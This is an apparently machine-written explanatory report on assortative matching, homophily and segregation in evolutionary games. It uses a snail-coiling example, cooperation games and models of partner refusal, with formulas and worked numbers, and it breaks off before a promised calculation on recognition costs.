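# Homophily and assortative matching in evolutionary games: when strategies segregate and when segregation is stable

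## What do assortative matching, homophily and segregation mean in an evolutionary game?

Evolutionary game theory studies how traits spread through a population when each trait's success depends on the traits everyone else has. R. A. Fisher used this reasoning in 1930 to explain why mammals produce roughly equal numbers of males and females, and John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the theory's central idea, evolutionary stability, into wide use in 1973 with a paper on animal conflict. Economists, sociologists and philosophers now apply the same models to beliefs and norms, which people pass on by learning.

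Standard models of evolutionary games assume that individuals meet at random, but relatives often live close together and people choose their friends. Assortative matching, or assortment, is any process by which individuals meet their own type more often than they would at random. Homophily is a tendency to interact with one's own type. Segregation is the extreme case of assortment, in which types interact only, or almost only, among themselves.

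Land snails provide a simple example. Their shells coil to the right or left, and two snails with opposite coils have trouble mating. In flat-shelled species, their genitals usually cannot engage. In taller-shelled species, such as the Polynesian tree snail *Partula suturalis*, mixed pairs can mate with some adjustment. *Speciation and Gene Flow between Snails of Opposite Chirality* (Davison, Chiba and colleagues, 2005) cites experiments that gave *Partula* snails no choice of partner. Pairs with opposite coils mated only 20% as often as pairs with like coils and produced fewer young.

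### A game with two types

A payoff matrix lists an individual's payoff from an encounter for each combination of its own type and its partner's. Suppose the payoff is 5 when both partners have the same coil and 1 when their coils differ. These values keep the 20% ratio but ignore the smaller broods.

| | Partner coils right | Partner coils left |
|---|---|---|
| Right-coiled snail earns | 5 | 1 |
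| Left-coiled snail earns | 1 | 5 |

The 5 is the own-type payoff, a, and the 1 is the cross-type payoff, b. Type here means the direction of coil, but in other models it means a strategy, such as cooperating or defecting.

Under random matching, the chance of meeting a right-coiled snail equals the share of right-coiled snails in the population, x. A right-coiled snail then earns 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x on average, and a left-coiled snail earns 5 − 4x. If 60% of the snails coil right, right-coiled snails average 3.4 and left-coiled snails average 2.6. Snails with the more common coil earn more only because their coil is more common, which biologists call positive frequency dependence.

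Under the replicator dynamics, a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the rule from a step between generations, in which a type's next share is its present share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. With 60% right-coiled snails the average is 3.08, so the next share is 0.6 × 3.4 / 3.08, or about 66%. Over the following three generations it rises to about 75%, 86% and 95%. For small steps the rule becomes a differential equation, which in this game is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(8x − 4), up to a factor that affects only the speed. Change stops if all snails coil right, all coil left, or the mix is exactly half and half. The half-and-half mix is unstable because any small surplus of one coil grows.

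This equation is an idealisation, which *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) uses to describe very large populations without internal structure. It also assumes that offspring take after their parents. This is only roughly true of snails, because the mother's genes, not the snail's own, set the direction of coil. In Davison and colleagues' model, if 40% of snails coil left and there is no mixed mating, one in five offspring of left-coiled snails still coils right. So even complete segregation in mating does not necessarily separate two lineages.

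A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it can resist invasion by a small number of individuals doing something else. A strategy s passes Maynard Smith's formal test if, for every alternative t, either s earns more against s than t does, or the two earn the same against s and s earns more against t than t earns against itself. Both coils pass, because a left-coiled newcomer in an all-right population earns 1 while the residents earn 5, and the reverse holds in an all-left population. Each coil can resist invaders as long as they make up less than half of the population.

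The test's rule for ties also matters. Suppose left-coiled pairs earned only 1, the same as mixed pairs. A right-coiled newcomer in an all-left population would then do exactly as well as the residents, so nothing would select against it. Once a second newcomer arrived, the two could meet and earn 5, and their coil would spread.

The field evidence fits the basic game. Even in snail species that have both coils, most populations have only one, and in *Partula suturalis* the mixed populations occupied narrow zones between right-coiled and left-coiled areas. But the game does not explain how a rare coil becomes common. Davison and colleagues argue that payoffs also depend on neighbouring species. Where a closely related left-coiled species lives nearby, a rare right-coiled snail wastes less time and fewer gametes on it, and that gain can outweigh the difficulty of finding a mate.

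### Measuring assortment

When matching is not random, an individual's chance of meeting each type can differ from that type's share of the population. If p(j|i) is the probability that an individual of type i interacts with type j, the average payoff of type i is the sum of its payoffs against each type, weighted by these probabilities. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, call assortment positive at a given population mix if p(i|i) is greater than type i's share for every type i. Assortment is neutral if every individual meets each type with probability equal to that type's share.

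A high p(i|i) therefore does not guarantee positive assortment. Suppose 95% of the snails in a population coil right, and snails of both types meet their own type 90% of the time. Left-coiled snails then meet their own type far more often than the 5% expected from random meetings, but right-coiled snails meet theirs less often than the 95% expected. So if p(i|i) = 0.9 for every type, assortment is not positive when one type makes up more than 90% of the population.

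The index of assortativity, α, puts the sorting between two types into one number. It is the chance that a type-1 individual meets type 1, minus the chance that a type-2 individual does:

α = p(1|1) − p(1|2)

The index of assortativity is 0 under random matching and 1 under complete segregation. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* applies the index to cooperators and defectors, and connects it to W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, in which a trait for helping relatives can spread because relatives tend to carry the same genes.

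A positive index does not guarantee positive assortment. In the 95% example, α is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though right-coiled snails meet their own kind less often than by chance. Izquierdo and colleagues give a milder case with two equally common types. Type 1 meets its own kind 70% of the time and type 2 does so 40% of the time, so α is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, yet type 2 meets its own kind less often than the 50% expected by chance.

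Such figures look contradictory because they cannot arise if every individual has exactly one partner. Out of 100 snails in the 95% example, 9.5 right-coiled snails would need a left-coiled partner, but only 0.5 left-coiled snails would have a right-coiled one. The figures are possible if a payoff counts only for the individual who sought out the encounter, since many seekers can then choose the same partner. If every encounter counts equally for both sides, p(i|i) equals type i's share plus α times the share of the other type. An α of 0.8 then means that right-coiled snails meet their own kind 99% of the time and left-coiled snails 81% of the time. Under that condition, a positive index and positive assortment are equivalent.

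In the usual reference model, an individual meets its own type with a constant probability α and otherwise meets someone at random. This implies that a newcomer, such as a lone left-coiled snail in a right-coiled population, would still meet another of its type with probability α, even though there are none.

In the snail game, constant assortment multiplies the payoff gap between right-coiled and left-coiled snails by 1 − α. When 95% of snails are right-coiled, random matching gives right-coiled snails a payoff of 4.8 and left-coiled snails 1.2. With α = 0.8, the payoffs are 4.96 and 4.24, so the majority still takes over, but more slowly. At α = 1, both types earn 5 and selection between them stops.

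### Sorting, preference and refusal

A given value of α can have different causes. Izquierdo and colleagues adopt Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's (1982) distinction between structural and selective assortment. Structural assortment arises when different types find themselves in different surroundings, for instance because the young settle near their parents. A snail deep inside right-coiled territory meets right-coiled snails whatever it does. Selective assortment arises when an individual inspects a few potential partners and picks one, and it grows stronger as the individual inspects more of them. Both can operate at once. Bergstrom's *Models of Assortative Matching* (2012) makes a similar distinction between two statistical models. One corresponds to Sewall Wright's coefficient of inbreeding. In the other, individuals meet at random and are more likely to match if they are alike.

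The word homophily tends to blur the difference between a pattern of interaction and its cause. In sociology, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook's *Birds of a Feather* (2001) used it for the principle that similarity breeds connection, in ties ranging from marriage to work and advice. McPherson and colleagues (2021) define it as a higher probability of connection between similar entities, and call it a property of social systems. This definition describes a pattern without specifying its cause. Some evolutionary models use the word in the same way. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026), homophily is a table of interaction probabilities that are highest between like types.

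A matching process can sort individuals even if they have no preferences. McNally, Bernardy and colleagues (2017) studied cholera bacteria that kill neighbouring competitors with a molecular weapon in *Killing by Type VI secretion drives genetic phase separation*. In densely packed populations, the killing alone separates mixed strains into patches.

Individuals may prefer their own type without the population becoming sorted by type. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023), a type is a set of preferences, and agents with "parochial" preferences get satisfaction only from partners of their own type. Whether they end up with such partners depends on who is willing to pair with whom. Wang and Wu contrast this with an earlier model by Newton, which assumes that parochial individuals match only with each other.

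Agents can segregate by choice even if none of them prefers their own type. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, some agents care only about their own payoff, and the others care only about playing a particular action, x. A selfish agent paired with an x-player gets 2. Two selfish agents can flip a coin over who plays x, which gives one of them 4 and the other 2, or 3 each on average. The selfish agents therefore pair with each other, the x-players are left with one another, and the population segregates completely.

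It is hard to infer a preference from observed segregation. In *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition*, Kempnich, Wölfer and colleagues (2026) followed two cohorts of new university students and found that the students segregated themselves within one term on two-thirds of the 16 traits analysed. The speed suggests that students chose similar friends, but similar students may also run into each other more often.

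Refusal is different again, because an individual chooses it on meeting the other type, and it can mean giving up a payoff. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily* examines a model by Feng Fu and colleagues in which each individual inherits a visible tag and a tendency to be homophilic or heterophilic (inclined towards the other type). Two individuals interact only if both are homophilic and share a tag, or if both are heterophilic and their tags differ. Otherwise both earn zero. In the snail game, a snail that refused the other coil would give up a payoff of 1 and get nothing unless a better partner came along, so whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how b compares with zero. Flat-shelled snails are not refusing when incompatible genitals prevent them from mating with the other coil. Wang and Wu's agents cannot refuse by staying alone either, because they always have a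 partner and can only change partners.

### Two senses of stable segregation

Wang and Wu call a set of pairings stable if every pair's way of playing is self-enforcing and no two individuals could both do strictly better by leaving their partners for each other. Mixed pairs of snails are unstable because two right-coiled snails with left-coiled partners earn 1 each and would earn 5 each if they paired up. A fully segregated population is stable because a snail that left for a partner with the other coil would drop from 5 to 1. This holds whether the coils are evenly split or one is rare.

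A segregated population can pass the rematching test and still lose one of its types. Suppose that left-coiled pairs earned 4 instead of 5, perhaps because they were slightly less healthy. The population would still pass the test, since a left-coiled snail would lose by leaving its partner. But left-coiled snails would leave only four-fifths as many offspring as right-coiled snails in every generation. Starting from an even split, they would fall below 10% of the population in ten generations and go on shrinking. If both kinds of pair earned exactly 5, selection would leave the shares unchanged, but nothing would restore them after a disturbance, and in a finite population chance alone could eliminate one type.

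In Wang and Wu's model, subjective preferences determine who pairs with whom, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. To be evolutionarily dominant, a type must earn at least as much on average as any competitor, whatever the competitor's share of the population.

Two types can also coexist without segregating. *Sexual selection maintains whole-body chiral dimorphism in snails* (Schilthuizen, Craze and colleagues, 2007) describes the snail group *Amphidromus*. In most of its species, left-coiled and right-coiled individuals live side by side in roughly equal numbers. Segregation by strategy lasts only if no two individuals would gain by changing partners and neither type earns so little that it dies out.

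## How does meeting one's own type change which strategies survive?

In the snail game, sorting slowed selection without changing which coil won, because both coils earned the same from partners like themselves. Sorting can reverse the outcome when one strategy does better among its own kind and another does better in mixed encounters. The standard example is cooperation. Here a player's type is its strategy, either cooperate or defect, and x is the share of cooperators in the population.

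### Cooperation under constant assortment

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a benefit v, which is greater than c. A defector does neither. Two cooperators earn v − c each, and two defectors earn 0 each. In a mixed pair, the defector earns v and the cooperator loses c. Defecting earns c more than cooperating whatever the partner does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Under random matching, cooperators die out.

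Now suppose that individuals meet their own type with constant probability α and otherwise meet someone at random. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)x. A defector can meet a cooperator only in a random encounter, so its partner cooperates with probability (1 − α)x. The average payoffs are:

Cooperator: v[α + (1 − α)x] − c

Defector: v(1 − α)x

The cooperators' payoff minus the defectors' payoff is αv − c. The terms containing x cancel because random encounters bring both types the same benefit. Cooperators therefore spread if α is greater than c/v, however rare or common they are. The replicator dynamics become dx/dt = x(1 − x)(αv − c).

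With v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the threshold value of α is one third. At α = 0.4, cooperators earn 0.1 more than defectors and take over. At α = 0.3, they earn 0.05 less and disappear. Iyer and Killingback (2020) show in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* that a population of only defectors is stable below the threshold and a population of only cooperators is stable above it, and that no value of α produces a stable mix of the two.

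Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza derived this condition in 1982, according to *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021). It has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin selection, under which a gene for helping spreads if the cost is less than the benefit times the relatedness of helper and recipient. Fletcher and Doebeli give a more general version in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009), which describes assortment as the most fundamental requirement for the evolution of altruism. Cooperators spread if v times (p(C|C) − p(C|D)) exceeds c, where p(C|C) is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates and p(C|D) is the chance that a defector's partner cooperates. The difference between the two probabilities is the index of assortativity, which can change with x.

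### Where the value of α comes from

Family structure can produce a constant α. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* calculates the index for relatives under both genetic and cultural inheritance. For example, suppose parents pair at random, and each child copies the strategy of one parent, chosen by a coin flip. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and therefore match. Otherwise they copy different parents, who paired at random. This is the constant-assortment process with α = 1/2, so cooperation between siblings spreads if v is more than twice c.

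Weaker inheritance lowers the index. If each child copies a parent with probability h and otherwise copies a random adult, two siblings are certain to match only if both copy the same parent. The index is then h²/2. At h = 0.8 it is 0.32, just under the threshold of one third in the example above, so cooperation fails. If the parents tend to resemble each other, with an index of m between them, the siblings' index rises to h²(1 + m)/2. With h still at 0.8, an m of 0.1 raises it to 0.35, and cooperation spreads again.

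Families also explain how a newcomer can meet its own type with probability α. The first mutant has no partner of its own type, but its offspring can interact with one another. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015) describe a setting of this kind in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, in which young interact partly with their nest-mates and partly with the population at large.

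Neighbourhoods have a similar effect. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ohtsuki and colleagues that cooperation can evolve on a network if v/c, the ratio of benefit to cost, exceeds the average number of neighbours. With four neighbours each, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. The result assumes weak selection and a population much larger than the neighbourhoods.

The αv > c rule assumes that strategies spread only through the payoffs they earn. In Cohen and colleagues' model, people also copy strategies from others of their generation, sometimes from the partner they have just played with. Partners meet at random, so p(C|C) and p(C|D) start out equal. Cooperation can still spread, because a person who has just received help is more likely than others to have met a cooperator, and so to copy one. If both strategies are equally easy to pick up, with probability T, the condition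 becomes c < v × aT/(1 − T), where a is the chance that the person copied is the partner. If one strategy is easier to pick up, the condition no longer has the form of Hamilton's rule. Without any link between playing and copying, the benefit v drops out, and only the copying bias and the cost matter.

Constant assortment can also change which beliefs spread. In *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, one type is biased towards thinking that people can gain together, so it invests more in public goods. Under random matching, this type wins only if competitive conditions occur less than half the time. If a fraction α of the population matches with its own type, the cutoff rises. In the simplest case, where the model's parameters are the same for both kinds of conditions, the cutoff becomes (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.2, this type can win even if conditions are competitive almost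 60% of the time.

### When a partner's choice changes the value of one's own

The donation game is unusual because cooperating costs the same whatever the partner does. In general, a game with two strategies needs four payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R | S |
| Defector earns | T | P |

R and P are own-type payoffs, and S and T are cross-type payoffs. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so R is greater than P. In the donation game R is v − c, S is −c, T is v and P is 0.

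When cooperators are very rare, a defector almost always meets another defector and earns P. A cooperator earns αR + (1 − α)S, because it meets its own type with probability α and otherwise meets a defector. (The same weighting by α reappears in models where preferences evolve instead of strategies.) If R is greater than S, rare cooperators can invade when

α > (P − S)/(R − S).

The numerator is how much less a cooperator earns than a defector when each faces a defector. The denominator is how much more a cooperator earns when its partner cooperates instead of defecting. For the donation game, the formula again gives c/v.

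In a population of cooperators, residents earn R and a rare defector earns αP + (1 − α)T, so cooperators resist invasion if α > (T − R)/(T − P). In the donation game this threshold is c/v, the same as the threshold for cooperators to invade defectors, but the two usually differ. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperators can invade once α exceeds one third, but they cannot keep defectors out until α exceeds one half. At α = 0.4, a cooperator earns 1.2 + 1.8x and a defector earns 1 + 2.4x, so the population settles with one third cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma where the threshold for resisting defectors is the lower one, both pure populations are stable when α is between the two thresholds, and the initial share of cooperators determines which strategy takes over. Cooney and colleagues attribute the two-threshold result to Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza, who showed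 that cooperation is the only evolutionarily stable strategy at high enough assortment and that defection is stable at low enough assortment.

Assortment can reduce the share of cooperators needed at the start, as in Iyer and Killingback's "sculling game". Two people share a rowing boat, and rowing is worthwhile only if the other person rows too. In one version, R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 0.5 and P = 0. Under random matching, rowers take over only if they start above 50% of the population. With α = 0.2, this threshold falls to 25%, and when α is above one third, rowers take over from any starting share.

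More assortment does not always favor cooperators over defectors. Cooney and colleagues show that as assortment α rises, the cooperators' payoff advantage changes at the rate (1 − x)(R − S) + x(T − P), where x is the fraction of cooperators. This rate is positive at every mix if both types prefer a cooperating partner, as in the donation game. In their counterexample, R = 10, S = 1, T = 8 and P = 9, so defectors do better with one another than with cooperators and also benefit from assortment. Once cooperators make up more than 90% of the population, extra assortment helps defectors more than it helps cooperators.

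The same study covers small populations, where chance can override selection. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and another dies at random. Cooney and colleagues compare the chance that a single cooperator's descendants take over a population of defectors with the chance that a single defector's descendants take over a population of cooperators. In the donation game, the ratio of the first chance to the second is exp[w(N − 1)(αv − c)], where N is the population size and w is the strength of selection. The ratio exceeds 1 when αv > c, the same condition as before. With 101 individuals, w = 0.1 and the earlier α of 0.4, a lone cooperator is about 2.7 times as likely to take over as a lone defector.

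### Choosing a partner from a sample

A constant α fits families better than it fits partner choice, because people looking for a partner of their own type have more trouble finding one when that type is rare. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza modelled this kind of partner choice as selective assortment, and Izquierdo and colleagues extended their model to any number of strategies.

Each individual sees k random candidates and can tell which strategy they use. It picks one of its own type if there is one in the sample, and otherwise it picks at random. With k = 1 there is no choice, and matching is random. The chance that one candidate is not of type i is 1 − x_i, where x_i is that type's share. The chance that none of the k candidates is of type i is therefore (1 − x_i)^k, which gives

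p(i|i) = 1 − (1 − x_i)^k.

Payoffs follow directly. A cooperator earns R unless all its candidates defect, in which case it earns S. A defector earns P unless all its candidates cooperate, in which case it earns T:

Cooperator: R − (1 − x)^k (R − S)

Defector: P + x^k (T − P)

Each individual counts only the encounter that it sought out.

In the donation game with k = 2, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − x)², and a defector's with probability x². The difference, 2x(1 − x), is the index of assortativity. It is 0.5 when the population is evenly split and falls towards zero as either type becomes rare. Cooperators increase in frequency when 2x(1 − x)v > c. With v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, this requires x(1 − x) > 1/6, so x must lie between about 0.21 and 0.79.

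Both ends of that range are rest points, but only the upper one is stable. If fewer than 21% of the population cooperate, cooperators rarely meet one another and die out. If they start above 21%, the population moves to 79% cooperators and stays there. At that point cooperators meet cooperators about 96% of the time, defectors meet them 62% of the time, and both earn about 0.93.

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) models agents that copy more successful agents. Assortative networks have more cooperation than networks that connect everyone, but here too it emerges only if there are enough cooperators at the start. Unlike in the sampling model, the population always ends up with a single strategy.

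Larger samples widen the range in which cooperators gain ground. For the same v and c, the rest points are as follows:

| Sample size k | Cooperators die out below | Cooperators settle at | Chance that a defector then picks a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always die out | – | – |
| 2 | 21% | 79% | 62% |
| 3 | 13% | 87% | 66% |
| 5 | 8% | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | 67% |

The last column hardly changes. Better searching makes defectors rarer, but those that remain at the stable mix still exploit cooperators about two-thirds of the time. If they were less successful, their numbers would fall, they would meet each other less often, and their payoff would recover.

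In some games, cooperators cannot persist if individuals see too few candidates. The index is highest at an even split, where it equals 1 − 2^(1−k), so cooperators can persist only if c/v is below this value. The limit is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.75 for k = 3, so if the cost were 80% of the benefit, individuals would have to see at least four candidates.

In the model, defectors also choose other defectors, although they would earn more from cooperators. This preference accounts for half of the assortment at k = 2. If defectors took partners at random while cooperators still chose their own type, the index would be x(1 − x), which never exceeds 0.25, and cooperation would fail in the example. A sample of three would be just enough for cooperation to survive. If defectors also sought cooperators, and cooperators could not refuse them, the index would be zero and defection would win at any sample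 size.

### Why a lone defector prevents full cooperation

Full cooperation is never stable in the prisoner's dilemma under selective assortment, even if k is very large. A single defector in a population of cooperators would prefer to pair with another defector, but all k candidates it sees are cooperators, so it picks one and earns T. The cooperators earn R, which is less (1 versus 1.5 in the worked example). The defector's descendants therefore multiply until they are common enough to find one another.

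Full defection, by contrast, remains stable at every sample size k. A lone cooperator sees only defectors, so it loses c, while the defectors earn 0 against each other. Izquierdo and colleagues show that k does not affect the stability of any pure population. Whether a newcomer can invade depends only on what it earns against the residents and what the residents earn against each other, and k changes neither.

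Under constant assortment, by contrast, full cooperation can be stable. With α = 0.4, a rare defector meets another defector 40% of the time and earns 0.9 on average, less than the cooperators' 1. Whether assortment can eliminate defectors thus depends on its source, because a rare defector meets other defectors when it interacts with its siblings but not when it chooses partners from the whole population.

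### Snowdrift, stag hunt and harmony games

Izquierdo and colleagues sort two-strategy games into four kinds by whether T is greater than R and whether S is greater than P.

| Game | Payoffs | Random matching | Choosing from a large sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R, P > S | Defectors take over | Most starting mixes lead to a stable mix close to full cooperation |
| Snowdrift | T > R, S > P | A stable mix | A stable mix close to full cooperation |
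| Stag hunt | R > T, P > S | Either can take over, depending on the start | Cooperators take over from most starting mixes |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | Cooperators take over | Cooperators take over |

In the snowdrift game, two people are in a car stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather shovel than stay stuck, but would prefer the other to do it. Izquierdo and colleagues use the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Half the population shovels under random matching, about 86% with two candidates and 97% with ten. The share never reaches 100%, because a lone shirker among shovellers earns 4 while they earn 3. Iyer and Killingback show that it can reach 100% under constant assortment. If getting home is worth v to each person and a pair that cooperates shares the cost c, everyone ends up shovelling once α exceeds c/(2v), which is half the assortment that the donation game requires.

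In a stag hunt, assortment makes it easier for cooperation to start. Suppose two hunters who go after a stag together earn 4 each, a hunter who tries alone earns nothing, and anyone can catch a hare worth 3. Under random matching, stag hunting spreads only if more than 75% of the population already does it. If stag hunters can look for one another among two candidates, the threshold falls to 50%, and with ten candidates it falls to about 13%. Once everyone hunts stag, a lone hare hunter earns 3 while the others earn 4, so full cooperation is stable here even without assortment.

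In the harmony game, cooperators win whether or not players prefer their own type, but a preference for the other type can reverse this. Suppose R = 1, T = 0.8, S = 0.2 and P = 0, and everyone chooses a partner of the other type if at least one of ten candidates is of that type. Most encounters are then mixed, and in a mixed pair the defector earns four times as much as the cooperator. Cooperators fall to about 3% of the population, unless they start above about 97%. Izquierdo and colleagues find more generally that, with strong sorting towards the other type, most of the population moves towards whichever strategy does better in mixed pairs, even if everyone would earn more in a population of cooperators. Preferring the other type hardly changes the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, since defectors already win it.

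### More than two strategies

With several strategies, which ones survive depends on how well each does against itself. Izquierdo and colleagues illustrate this with a coordination game in which two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. If they choose the same number, each earns that number, and otherwise they earn nothing. A population in which everyone plays the same number is stable at any sample size, even if the number is 1, because a lone newcomer playing a different number has nobody to match.

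Suppose that 70% of players use strategy 1, 20% use strategy 2 and 10% use strategy 3. Under random matching, their average payoffs are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, so strategy 1 spreads. With five candidates, strategy 2 earns the most, about 1.3. With ten, strategy 3 earns the most, about 1.95, because its players now find one another 65% of the time. As the number of candidates k increases, strategy 3 can spread from a smaller initial share.

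In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim compensation of 2, 3 or 4. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Undercutting the other person by one always earns more than matching their claim, and under random matching everyone ends up claiming 2, which leaves them all worse off than if they had all claimed 4. With large samples, most starting mixes instead lead nearly everyone to claim 4. A few still claim 3, since a lone undercutter among people who claim 4 earns 5.

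As k grows without limit, the chance of finding one's own type approaches 1 at any mix of strategies, so each strategy's payoff approaches its own-type payoff. The strategy with the highest own-type payoff then earns the most. If there is only one such strategy and k is large enough, Izquierdo and colleagues prove that the population comes to consist almost entirely of that strategy from any starting mix that contains all the strategies. Near-complete sorting therefore leaves little room for a second strategy unless the two earn equally well among themselves.

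The rarer the best strategy is, the larger the number of candidates, k, must be. If 1% of the population uses it, its users find each other 63% of the time with 100 candidates and about 95% of the time with 300. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza had a small number of candidates in mind, and in that case a superior strategy can still fail because its few users almost never meet.

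## When does selection favour refusing the other type?

In the models so far, everyone ends up with a partner, so a preference for one's own type can only change who that partner is. To model refusal, we must allow individuals to meet without interacting. Suppose that individuals meet at random and interact only if both accept. Otherwise, both earn 0 from the encounter. Each individual accepts its own type with probability p and the other type with probability q. A type here is anything that individuals can recognise on meeting, such as a shell's coil, a tag or a reputation for defecting.

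The payoffs a and b have the same meaning as before. *The Evolution of Homophily* (Fu, Nowak and colleagues, 2012) describes a as the reward for working in the same way, such as speaking the same language, and b as the reward for specialising, as when a farmer trades with a baker.

### Deriving the sign condition

Let x be the share of type 1 in the population. Suppose that other type-1 individuals accept their own type with probability P on average, and that type-2 individuals accept type 1 with probability Q. A type-1 individual meets its own type with probability x, and the two interact with probability pP. It meets the other type with probability 1 − x, and they interact with probability qQ. Its average payoff per encounter is therefore

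a·x·p·P + b·(1 − x)·q·Q.

Raising q leaves the first term unchanged. The second term grows by b(1 − x)Q for each unit of q, so the gain from accepting the other type more often is

b × (share of the other type) × (how often they accept).

A share and a probability cannot be negative, so they affect the size of the gain but not its sign. Accepting the other type gives the higher payoff when b is positive, and refusing does when b is negative. The own-type payoff a does not affect the gain. In the snail game, where a is 5 and b is 1, a right-coiled snail in a population with 60% right-coiled snails gets 3.4 on average if everyone accepts everyone. If it refused left-coiled snails, it would get 0.6 × 5 = 3. Raising a to 500 would increase both averages, but refusing would still lower the snail's average by 0.4.

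This holds because accepting one partner does not use up a chance to interact with another, as it would if time or partners were limited. It also requires p and q to vary separately. In the basic version of Fu and colleagues' model, an individual that accepts its own type with probability p accepts the other type with probability 1 − p, so it cannot accept everyone and can only become more open to one type by becoming less open to the other. The own-type payoff then matters a great deal. Suppose there are 61 right-coiled snails and 40 left-coiled snails, and the left-coiled snails accept each type half the time. The right-coiled snails do better by all accepting only each other than by all accepting only left-coiled snails if a is greater than b/3. Fu and colleagues also studied an extension with a separate q.

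### Why compulsory matching hides the sign

Every agent in Wang and Wu's model has a partner, so adding 10 to every payoff would raise everyone's earnings by 10 without changing any comparison. Wang and Wu therefore assume that all material payoffs are positive. Antoci, Sabatini and Sarracino (2016) note in *Online Networks, Social Interaction and Segregation* that adding a constant to any column of the payoff matrix does not change the replicator dynamics either. A column lists what each strategy earns against one kind of partner, so the constant raises every strategy's payoff against that partner by the same amount.

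When interaction is optional, a constant added to every payoff goes only to individuals who interact. Suppose we subtract 2 from both payoffs in the snail game, so that a is 3 and b is −1. If every encounter must go ahead, the averages for right-coiled and left-coiled snails fall from 3.4 and 2.6 to 1.4 and 0.6. The gap is still 0.8, so right-coiled snails still spread. But a right-coiled snail that can refuse left-coiled ones averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if it does, compared with 1.4 if it accepts everyone. With the original payoffs, refusing would have lowered its average by 0.4, from 3.4 to 3.

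Zero is therefore the payoff an individual gets if the encounter does not take place. Two people might enjoy a conversation and still have a negative b, if each would have enjoyed a quiet evening more. Wang and Wu say that their results extend to agents who can stay unmatched, provided that staying unmatched gives a lower payoff than the worst possible match. This condition amounts to assuming that b is positive.

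### Positive, zero and negative cross-type payoffs

If b is positive, accepting the other type gives a higher payoff than refusing as soon as anyone on the other side accepts. If nobody does, q has no effect on payoffs, so no individual can gain by changing alone. Mutual refusal is therefore an equilibrium, but a weak one. Suppose mutation makes 5% of left-coiled snails accept everyone. With the original payoffs, a right-coiled snail that accepts them earns 0.4 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.02 more than one that refuses. Accepters spread among right-coiled snails, which makes accepting more valuable for left-coiled snails, and so on until everyone accepts. By Maynard Smith's test, refusing is not evolutionarily stable, because it ties with accepting when everyone else refuses but does worse against accepters.

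Mutual refusal may still last a long time, because the gain from accepting is tiny while accepters are rare. Under the replicator dynamics, in an evenly split population with b = 1, accepters take about ten times as long to reach half of each type when they start at 1% as when they start at 10%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily* reports simulations with positive payoffs in which indiscriminate interaction wins in the long run.

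If b is exactly zero, accepting and refusing earn the same, so q drifts by chance. Antoci and colleagues model people who use social networking sites and people who meet only face to face, and argue that the two groups will discriminate against each other if meeting brings them "a null or a negative reward". This agrees with the sign condition when the reward is negative, but a zero reward gives no reason to refuse unless the encounter takes time away from something better.

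If b is negative, selection lowers q on both sides, but one refusal is enough to stop an encounter. Once everyone on one side refuses, selection stops acting on the other side's willingness, which no longer has any effect. Suppose that 80% of the population is type 1, b is −1, and 90% of each type start out accepting everyone. Suppose also that individuals copy more successful members of their own type, so the types' shares stay fixed. Minority members meet the other type in four encounters out of five, compared with one in five for majority members, so they gain much more from refusing. Under the replicator dynamics, accepters vanish from the minority while their share of the majority falls only from 90% to about 82%. Most of the majority still accept the minority only because the minority's refusals have ended contact between the types.

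After that, acceptance can drift upwards in one type without reducing fitness. Selection resumes only when both types contain accepters again, and it then makes accepters rarer. The types stay segregated while their acceptance rules keep changing.

Individuals who cannot refuse selectively may refuse everyone. Antoci and colleagues' model includes a strategy of withdrawing from social life for a constant payoff. As a simplified example, suppose that meeting one's own kind pays 3, meeting the other kind pays −2 and staying at home pays 1. In an evenly split society, someone who goes out averages 0.5, which is less than the payoff from staying at home. If that person could turn down only the other kind, and each refused meeting paid 0, the average would be 1.5. Antoci and colleagues find that the less the two groups enjoy meeting each other, the wider the range of starting mixes from which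 everyone ends up isolated. When a society of either group alone would also be stable, everyone is worse off in isolation than in either of those single-group societies.

### When telling the types apart has a cost

Recognising a type can take time or effort. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily* notes that such a cost would quickly eliminate homophily from a population with only one tag left, because there is no other type to refuse. This report's own calculation, below, adds a small cost to a population that still has two types.

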